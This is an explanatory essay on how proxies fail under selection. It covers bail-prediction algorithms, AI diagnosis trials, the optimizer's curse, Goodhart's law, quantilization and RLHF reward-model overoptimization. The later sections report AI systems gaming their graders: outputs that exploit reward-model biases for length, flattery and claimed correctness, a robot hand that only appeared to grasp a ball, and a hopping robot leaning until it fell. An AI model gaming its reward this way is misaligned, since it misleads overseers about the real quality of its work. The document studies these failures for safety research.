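Most American courts ask bail judges to consider public safety as well as the risk of flight. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the study with 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, predicting either failure to appear or rearrest. The algorithm reduced this combined outcome by 18.8 per cent at the same release rate, or reduced jailing by 24.5 per cent at the same rate of failures to appear and rearrests.

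Rearrest is a weaker measure here because, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note, the difference between arrests and offending is partly systematic. An algorithm scored on rearrest gets credit for learning where the police are most active. A judge who discounted minor arrests from a heavily policed area would score worse, even if she was right about how people behave.

The New York figures on rearrest are less exposed to this problem, because that algorithm was trained to predict missed court dates and so could not learn police habits from rearrest labels. Its inputs did include past arrests, which also depend on policing. Another model, trained on arrests for murder, rape and robbery, reduced those arrests by 57.3 per cent at the same release rate. Arrests for such serious crimes probably depend less on where officers patrol than arrests for drug possession do.

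The study is therefore strong evidence that an algorithm can predict missed court dates better than New York's judges, and fairly good evidence that it can do the same for rearrest. Whether it can also predict offending better depends on how much policing differs between defendants who commit similar crimes, which can't be determined from court records.

### Decisions that no preferences could explain

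The bail study pools the judges, which in effect assumes that they all have the same aims and equally useful private information. Rambachan drops these assumptions in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) and examines each judge separately. He asks whether any stable preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk and any private information, could explain the judge's decisions.

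Suppose a judge wants to avoid both releasing people who will miss court and jailing people who would have turned up. However she weighs these errors, her best policy is to release defendants whose risk of missing court is below some threshold and jail the rest. Private information may change her estimate of a defendant's risk, but not the policy. If her estimates are accurate, no group she releases should miss court at a rate above the threshold, and no group she jails would have missed court at a rate below it. She has therefore made a systematic mistake if one group she releases misses court more often than another group she jails possibly could have.

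Nobody knows how often jailed defendants would have missed court, but other judges' decisions set an upper limit. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of every 100 defendants with good records, and 4 of them miss court. More lenient judges release 95 out of 100 similar defendants, and 6 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, the total would be 11. So at most 7 of the 20 defendants the first judge jails would have missed court, or 35 per cent. If she also releases people with bad records and 45 per cent of them miss court, she has wrongly treated the jailed group as the riskier one.

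A judge might still have reasons to treat some defendants differently, such as wanting to be lenient towards the young. Rambachan therefore allows the threshold to vary with a few characteristics and looks for wrong rankings only among people who share them. He applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had made 243,118 of the decisions he studied. Testing many judges will produce some failures by chance, so the paper's 2022 version also gives results corrected for this.

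| Characteristics that may affect the threshold | Judges who fail the test | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

This is the basis for Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges (five of the 25) make systematic mistakes. Others may make mistakes that the test is too weak to detect. The judges who failed the test responded too little to the difference between the safest and riskiest defendants, and their worst errors all involved defendants at either end of the risk range.

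The test assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random and that only the listed characteristics affect a judge's preferences. The second assumption is important because Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic could affect preferences, almost any pattern of decisions could be explained without bad forecasts. A judge who jailed men accused of domestic violence to protect their partners might fail the test even if she knew that most of them would come to court. Rambachan found similar results when he counted rearrest as well as failure to appear, which makes concern for public safety a less likely explanation. But no version of the test can distinguish a bad forecast from an aim the researcher has not considered.

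Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test with algorithms. Since no one knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, he compared the worst results consistent with the data, counting both missed court dates and unnecessary jailing. An algorithm that took over only the decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants never did worse than the judges and did up to 20 per cent better. An algorithm that decided every case did better with most weightings of the two harms but worse with some. Rambachan suggests that these judges may have had useful private information about defendants in the middle of the range. The bail study's finding that private information was mostly noise may therefore be true on average but not for every kind of case.

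### Medical yardsticks

Selective labels also arise when emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, because untested patients have no test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2022 study of misdirected testing used later health records in place of the missing results. Among patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk but doctors had not tested, the records showed serious heart problems and deaths. As in the bail study, chance variation in decisions also helped. Rambachan notes that staffing makes doctors more likely to order stress tests on some days of the week, so similar patients get different amounts of testing.

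Later heart attacks and deaths are much closer to the target than a hospital bill, and they depend less on the first doctor's opinion. But they don't measure how much a test would have helped. A doctor may decide not to test a very frail patient because the patient could not survive the surgery that might follow. If that patient later dies, the record looks the same as it would after a missed diagnosis.

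Diagnosis contests avoid selective labels by using cases whose answers are already known. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced one such study, published in Science. The system tested, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes an earlier version, in which a player starts with a short summary of the case and must ask another model for each further finding. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right in 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1 per cent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians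 46.8 per cent. The system's tests would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

This yardstick comes close to measuring diagnostic skill. Both sides had to find the same answer and could ask for the same facts, and the difference in their scores is far too large for a few disputed diagnoses to explain. The choice of doctors is easier to object to. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard, whereas these doctors were generalists working alone. They also had no patient to look at, so they lost any private information they might have gained at the bedside.

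The emergency cases are more typical of everyday medicine, but all came from admitted patients. This leaves out people doctors sent home, including anyone they sent home by mistake. These cases therefore allow a comparison of how well people and algorithms diagnose admitted patients, but not of how well they decide whom to admit.

Another study in Science tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the cases of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers graded the model at three stages between arrival and admission, and that it matched and often outperformed doctors. Real cases at successive stages are closer to the decisions doctors face, because early on they have to act on incomplete information. But the patients had already received treatment, so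 the study could not measure whether the model's advice would have improved their health.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital with consenting patients, who will also receive their usual care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. If they counted every disagreement as an error by the system, the doctors would get a perfect score by definition. To find out who was right, the researchers would have to follow the patients and see what illnesses they turned out to have.

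## Why does selecting harder on a proxy make its errors worse?

Mean squared error counts every case equally, but organisations often act only on the cases with the highest scores. The hospital in the health-cost study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile, and an employer with one vacancy and a hundred applicants hires one of them. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours options with extreme scores. As it rises, the errors among the selected cases become less and less typical of errors in general. To see why, write

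proxy = target + error.

A high score can come from a high value of the target, a large positive error or some of each. Selecting the people with the highest scores therefore favors positive errors as well as high target values, so their scores overstate the target on average, even if the errors average zero across everyone.

### The top 1 per cent

Suppose the target and the error are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their sum, the proxy, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1 per cent of a bell curve average 2.67 standard deviations above its mean, so the top 1 per cent on the proxy have a mean score of 2.67 × 1.41 ≈ 3.77. On average, the target and the error each contribute half of that score, or about 1.88.

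| Share selected | Average proxy | Average target | Average target if it were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The average error among the people selected rises from 0 to 2.38 down the table, so selecting harder makes the errors worse. But the average target rises just as fast. At every level of selection, an organisation using this proxy gets 71 per cent of the average target it would get if it could see the target itself.

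The proxy becomes less informative about the people who remain. Its correlation with the target is 0.71 across everyone but about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent, because their scores are so close together that error largely determines their order. An employer who checked the proxy only on the people it had hired might conclude that the proxy was nearly useless, even though it had been very useful for choosing them from all the applicants.

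If someone measured the top 1 per cent again with an equally noisy instrument, their average would fall from 3.77 to 1.88, because the new errors would average zero. This is *regression to the mean*. When both parts follow bell curves, the best guess for one person is

expected target = average + reliability × (proxy − average),

where the reliability, as with the frailty readings, is the share of the variance that is not error, here a half.

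The average error from the clinic's proxy gap also grows under selection, although the gap is systematic. Suppose that before the gap is added, scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 12 in both groups, and that g is 9. Nearby patients are half of all patients, but they fill 77 per cent of the places if the clinic takes the top half, 96 per cent if it takes the top tenth and 99 per cent if it takes the top hundredth. The average overstatement among the selected patients rises from 4.9 points to 8.2 and then 8.8. It can't go above 9, which limits how much the gap can lower the selected patients' average need. But when the overstatement is close to that limit, the programme has almost no distant patients.

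### The optimizer's curse

The same effect occurs when people choose between plans. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. The average shortfall rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

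Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* that the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero because nobody picked that option for its estimate.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. (The original article gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) The disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If every nurse's rating of every patient is 2 points too high, the ranking does not change.

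A choice subject to this kind of curse can still be a good one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the error lies in the optimistic forecast. In the examples so far, the option with the highest estimate is still the best available bet. A reader's comment on the post compares the optimizer's curse to the *winner's curse* in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. The forecast matters a great deal in that case because the bidder has to do the work at that price.

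The remedy is *shrinkage*, which means moving each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability, as in the formula above. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, develop a version for the randomised tests that companies use to choose between product changes. Shrinkage corrects the forecast. It doesn't change the ranking if all the estimates are equally reliable, but if some are more reliable than others, it can also improve the choice. For example, a reading 20 points above average from a hospital with a reliability of 0.6 shrinks to 12, while one 15 points above average from a hospital with a reliability of 0.9 shrinks to 13.5, so the second patient should come first.

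*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an extreme case. Suppose the target has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the proxy is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. Someone with a score of 10.4 has a target of either 0.4 or 20.4. The second is practically impossible, so the target is 0.4. Correcting every score this way turns an almost worthless guide for choosing people into an almost perfect one.

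To do this, the analyst has to know how targets and errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where that knowledge would come from. A model trained on plenty of data learns how much weight to give noisy inputs, but it shrinks its predictions towards the label, so any gap between the label and the true target remains.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

So far, selection has exposed the proxy's errors without changing the relationship between proxy and target. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, one of four they distinguish.

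- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches extreme cases in which the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- *Causal*: somebody acts to raise the proxy in a way that does not affect the target, such as a teacher who improves students' grades by changing them.
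- *Adversarial*: people with aims of their own manipulate the proxy or exploit its use, like the breeders in a story from colonial India who raised cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The regressional variant is unavoidable whenever a proxy is inexact. Selection alone can also produce the extremal variant, but the causal variant requires someone to intervene. For example, a manager at the clinic who cut patients' bills by cancelling their tests would lower the proxy without making anyone healthier. Demski and Garrabrant think that the variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation increases. A proxy that passes a test under mild selection may therefore still produce worse errors under harder selection.

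### When extreme errors are common

Even the regressional variant can be much worse than the first table suggests, because that table assumes bell curves, which make extreme errors very rare. The *tail* of a distribution is the part far from its average. In a light tail, such as a bell curve's, frequency falls very fast as values get more extreme. In a heavy tail, it falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One common heavy tail is a *power law*, in which doubling the size of a value divides its frequency by a fixed factor.

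How much a very high score tells us about the target depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose someone scores 10, and the score is the sum of target and error. If both follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, a target of 5 and an error of 5 are about 70 billion times as likely as a target of 0 and an error of 10. If the target still follows that curve but the error's frequency falls with the fourth power of its size, the target of 0 and error of 10 are about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, an extreme score is evidence of an extreme error and gives us almost no information about the target.

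To see the effect on selection, imagine 10,000 options whose targets follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. In one version, the errors follow the same bell curve. In the other, ten options chosen at random have an error of about 32 each, and the remaining 9,990 have no error. In both versions, the variance of the errors is 1 and the correlation between proxy and target is 0.71.

| Share selected | Average target, bell-curve errors | Average target, ten huge errors |
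|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.2% | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

With mild selection the second proxy is better, since most of its scores are exactly right. But the ten flukes always rank at the top, so they make up a tenth of the top 1 per cent, half of the top 0.2 per cent and all of the top 0.1 per cent. Selecting only the top 0.1 per cent therefore does no better than picking at random.

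If a validation study reported only the correlation, an organisation could not use it to distinguish these proxies. A random check would probably not help either, because a sample of 100 options has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a fluke. The organisation would find all ten flukes if it examined the 100 highest scorers.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results for light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, assuming that the target and error are independent and that every option with a proxy score above some threshold is selected. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average eventually falls back to its level without selection.

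El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between proxy and target among the options that survive selection. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and *strong* when it turns negative, making further selection harmful. With bell curves, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. For a target that cannot go above 1, the average target value rises to a plateau as selection tightens if the errors are exponential, but if they follow a power law, it rises, then drops sharply and ends up where it started.

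Selecting hard is especially risky when the target has an upper limit, because once the selected options are all close to the limit, only error can raise their scores further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and target, it is unsafe to select a smaller share than the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are too pessimistic as a general rule. When the error and the target both followed power laws and the error had the heavier tail, the harm in their calculation began only at about the top one in 4 million. When the target had the heavier tail, the proxy remained excellent however hard they selected.

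Selecting even harder can sometimes reverse the damage. In the example with ten flukes, selecting only the top few would help again, because the huge errors are all the same size and the flukes are therefore ranked by their targets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar recovery in numerical work with a *log-normal* error, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. They could not prove it, and they warn that the computation may be unreliable.

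### When the error depends on the target

All these results assume that the error has nothing to do with the target, which is often false. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in two cases. In the first, target and error follow bell curves but are correlated. If the target has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then at high thresholds

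average target ≈ threshold × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Suppose the target's variance, a, is 4 and the error's variance, b, is 1. If their covariance, c, is 0, the target accounts for 80 per cent of the threshold. If c is 1, so that the proxy tends to overrate good options, the target accounts for 71 per cent. If c is −1, it accounts for all of it. In all three cases the average target rises with the threshold, as it always does in this model when the target varies more than the error.

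In the other case, the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors go with the lowest targets. The average target then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises, which is worse than not selecting at all. A lighter tail can make it fall faster. Doubling the threshold divides the average target by four if the error's frequency falls with the third power of its size, and by sixteen if it falls with the fifth. This result comes from how Majka and El-Mhamdi tie the error to the target, so it is an example of what can go wrong and not a general rule about tails.

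They sort the possible outcomes into four types. Their definition of "strong" is stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's because it requires the target to fall to its minimum.

| Outcome | What harder selection does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart's law | The proxy stays informative and the target heads for its maximum | Heavy-tailed target, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation fades but the target still heads for its maximum | Two bell curves |
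| Weak | The target stays below its maximum | Light-tailed target, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | The target falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when the target is low |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an even worse example. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heavier when the target is lower. As selection gets harder, the average target value of what is selected falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance, even at every level of the target, would not reveal the problem.

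*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that these results are proved for specific families of distributions. They also describe the limit of ever-harder selection, and a hospital that selects 3 per cent of its patients may be far from that limit. Still, they show that a high overall correlation is poor evidence that a proxy is safe to maximise.

### Does human noise protect against this?

People apply a proxy less consistently than a machine does, and this can make their selections worse even though it reduces the average proxy error among the people selected. In the bell-curve example, suppose a person who selects by the proxy adds random errors of their own, also with a variance of 1. The total variance is now 3, and the average target of the top 1 per cent falls from 1.88 to 2.67/√3 = 1.54. The average proxy error falls by the same amount, because the noise weakens the selection for targets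 as much as the selection for errors.

The same curse affects the nurses' own ratings. If true need has a spread of 10 points, the same as the noise in one nurse's ratings, the 1 per cent of patients she rates highest have needs that average 18.8 points above the mean, but her ratings put them about 38 points above it. Reducing noise therefore helps under strong selection too. If the clinic averaged independent ratings from four nurses, the needs of the top 1 per cent would average 23.8 points above the mean.

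Noise does not help against huge errors either. If a careless official added noise with a variance of 1 to the scores of the 10,000 options, the ten flukes would still score far above the rest. Weaker selection would help. Choosing ten options at random from the top hundred gives an average target value of 2.43, while taking the ten highest gives 0.

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a general method called *quantilization*. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what people ordinarily do in that situation. The *quantilizer* ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top tenth (or some other fraction), with more common actions in the base distribution proportionally more likely to be picked.

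This limits the harm because a quantilizer that uses the top tenth can't choose any action more than ten times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, or a hundred times for the top hundredth. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 does 1,000 points of harm that the proxy misses, and this action also has the highest score. Someone who acted in the ordinary way would do 0.1 points of harm on average. A quantilizer would average 1 point with the top tenth and 10 points with the top hundredth. A maximiser would choose the harmful action every time and do 1,000 points of harm.

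Human behaviour is a useful base distribution because people seldom do disastrous things, not because they are inconsistent. A quantilizer based on reckless behaviour would have a weak guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how a designer would estimate the average harm in the base distribution. They worry that designers will be tempted to shrink the fraction, since this seems to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. A system that picks from the top tenth three times in a row can be 1,000 times as likely as a person to carry out a particular sequence of actions.

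Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. It holds if there is a limit to how far the proxy can understate an action's value. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of people has a guarantee. Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, and a system that maximised the reward leaned until it fell over.

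The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat systems that imitated the human players only on the hopping task, and only with the smallest fraction, the top hundredth. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory was a poor guide to these results, since its guarantee held only for one task, a pinball game. The evidence is good that limited selection is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but much weaker that it improves on ordinary behaviour.

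Choosing at random from the top scorers gives worse results when errors are mild. In the bell-curve example, picking at random from the top 10 per cent instead of taking the top 1 per cent lowers the average target value from 1.88 to 1.24. A lottery would also do little for the clinic, where the error is modest but affects everyone. With a gap of 9 points, nearby patients would still get 96 per cent of the places in a lottery among the top tenth. Lotteries protect against rare, enormous errors, so the clinic would do better to correct its proxy.

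### Ranking a pool and searching a space

An employer with a hundred applicants can't select harder than one in a hundred, but a computer searching for the best design, plan or sentence may compare millions of options. The largest error among those options tends to grow with their number, at a rate that depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about one in 1,000 is above 3.1 and one in a million is above 4.8, so a search a thousand times larger adds little to the largest error. If the share of errors above x is 1/x³, one in 1,000 is above 10 and one in a million is above 100, so the same increase in search makes the largest error about ten times larger.

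*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how more searching can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. In it, a program produces three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | How often it appears | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but attractive to the proxy | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

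Across the program's ordinary answers, the proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.88. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the program writes four answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to 0.84, because the four usually include a good answer and seldom include a bad one. With the same proxy, the average falls to 0.73 when the program writes 20 answers, slightly below the average for a single answer, and to 0.47 when it writes 100.

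Making attempts easier therefore increases the risk. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies this to science, where researchers may try many variants of a method and report only the best benchmark score. AI makes each attempt easier, so researchers can make more of them, and more of the reported gain may be luck that would disappear if the experiment were repeated.

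El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a larger search, for a system that recommends content to a user. The user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown before, and the proxy underestimates this drift. They drew 100,000 versions of the system at random, and the proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8 across these versions. The version with the best proxy score got 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 on the target, while another version scored 56,539 on the target. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a proxy that is good on average can fail badly for the one option a search selects.

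Selecting harder can also backfire in a fixed pool. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows that the people with the very best results can be less able than those just below them when luck plays a larger part in extreme results than in good ones. *When more selection is worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) studies selection over several periods, with performance equal to skill plus noise. The average skill of the survivors may rise at first and later fall if the noise in one period is related to the noise in the next. Repeated tests tend to average out luck that is independent each time, but luck that persists can carry the same people through every round.

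When an algorithm selects from an existing pool, somebody can usually inspect the result. The clinic's patients exist before the algorithm ranks them, and doctors can examine the top hundred. A search over actions, however, can produce options that nobody has seen and that may resemble nothing in past data. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a sufficiently rich space of options is bound to contain some that actively exploit the proxy, and that a powerful enough search will find them.

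*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this worry. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers have specified the proxy in astronomical detail. But the model also shows that, however little the designers can specify, some proxy would improve on the present state of affairs if they limited the system's capabilities enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will actually face. A hospital can do that by examining the patients at the top of its list. Designers of a system that searches millions of possible actions would have to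 test the proxy on the actions the search finds, and repeat the test whenever the search became more powerful.

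## What changes when the proxy is learned from human approval?

A chatbot can give a vast number of answers, and nobody has a formula for how good each one is. Developers therefore build one from human ratings, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A *reward model*, usually a language model altered to output a single number, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train a second language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In a simpler method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

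The target is the quality of the answer, the label is a rater's choice and the proxy is the reward model's score. Most reward models assume that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 1 point more than B, 73 per cent of raters should prefer A. Training infers the scores from raters' choices, so a 60–40 split implies a difference of about 0.4 points and a 90–10 split a difference of about 2.2. Disagreement between raters is therefore partly useful, because it shows how large the difference in scores is.

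### Where the errors enter

Some disagreement among raters comes from mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a rating into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, and variation in the same rater between sessions. The last two resemble the level noise and occasion noise of judges and nurses, and they largely average out over many raters. Error caused by a difficult item may not average out, because every rater can misread an ambiguous claim in the same way.

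Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks, such as spotting hate speech, where the right answer may differ from rater to rater. Averaging the answers then removes real differences between raters as well as mistakes. Suppose 60 per cent of people like short answers and 40 per cent like long ones. The reward model will score short answers about 0.4 points higher, and a language model trained only to maximise the score will write short answers for everyone.

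The reward model also keeps any bias that raters share, as the formula fitted to the nurses' ratings did. If a confident tone impresses raters as much as 1 point of real quality, the more confident of two equally good answers will win 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model will learn a 1-point bonus for confidence.

Training a language model to score highly adds a further error. A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those that people rated, and training pushes the language model towards whichever of these answers the reward model overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score from an AI grader as the sum of true quality, shared biases and noise. The biases include higher scores for length, for flattery and for answers that state that they are correct. *Reward hacking*, or gaming the grader,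 occurs when training raises the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays level or falls.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To see when this happens, researchers need to know the true quality of very many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

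They tracked how far the language model had drifted from its starting point, using a measure called *KL divergence*. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more often the new model writes it than the old one did, then average over the new model's answers. For best-of-n, the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n. As it grew, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d as the square root of the drift, the gold score under best-of-n closely followed

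gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the errors build up. The table shows the shape of the curve for invented values, with α at 1 and β at 0.25.

| Answers per question | Drift | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the result for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but only with much more drift.

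If the errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it fell mainly because the language model moved beyond the kinds of answers the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger reward models gave a higher peak and a slower decline. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same drift.

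*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the improvement a developer can get from a given amount of data. In its model, the limit grows roughly with the square root of either the drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the developer can allow about twice as much drift, but the limit on improvement rises by only about 41 per cent. The law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well. The paper also proves that the law has the same form when raters choose partly at random, so this kind of noise does not change how slowly improvement grows with more data.

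In both studies the "true" score came from another model. Gao's gold model always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no disagreement. They also could not be biased, because the gold score was true by definition. The experiment therefore isolated the errors that the search exploits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. With a shared bias of this kind, answers could start to become less useful while even the gold score was still rising.

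### A penalty for drifting

Developers usually try to stop the search before it goes wrong by training the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × drift,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is to keep the model close to answers that the reward model can judge. In Gao's experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't produce a better gold score at any given drift, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

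Kwa and colleagues, whose theorems on heavy-tailed errors appeared in the discussion of selection, show that the penalty can also fail completely. Suppose a model could raise its average reward by 1 point using only answers that the reward model overrates. If each is overrated by 100 points, the model needs to give one such answer in every 100 responses. The penalty depends on how rare such answers were at the start. The table compares bell-curve errors that have a standard deviation of 1 with heavy-tailed errors, where the share of answers overrated by more than x is 1/x³.

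| Size of the overrating | Share of responses needed | Drift, bell-curve errors | Drift, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.002 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, a model must drift further to exploit more extreme overratings, so the penalty discourages it from doing so. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the drift needed falls towards zero as the overratings become more extreme. A model could then get an enormous average reward while behaving almost exactly as it did before training, and be no more useful.

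Kwa and colleagues proved that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails, and most of the scores looked light-tailed. When they searched for strings of text that the larger model would overrate, the best string was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 units of drift and raise the reward by less than 0.03 points. On this evidence, the failure was not a practical problem for the reward models of 2024. However, the proof that the penalty works with light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

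Capping the reward rules out this failure, but models can still game a grader whose scores run only from 0 to 1.

### Training against an AI grader

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use an AI grader with a *rubric*, a list of things that a good answer to a given question should contain. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the grader marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the grader makes mistakes. The researchers, at Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the answers on the same rubrics, but these grades were not used in training.

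The researchers looked at criteria the grader had just begun to mark as met and counted how many of these new credits all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
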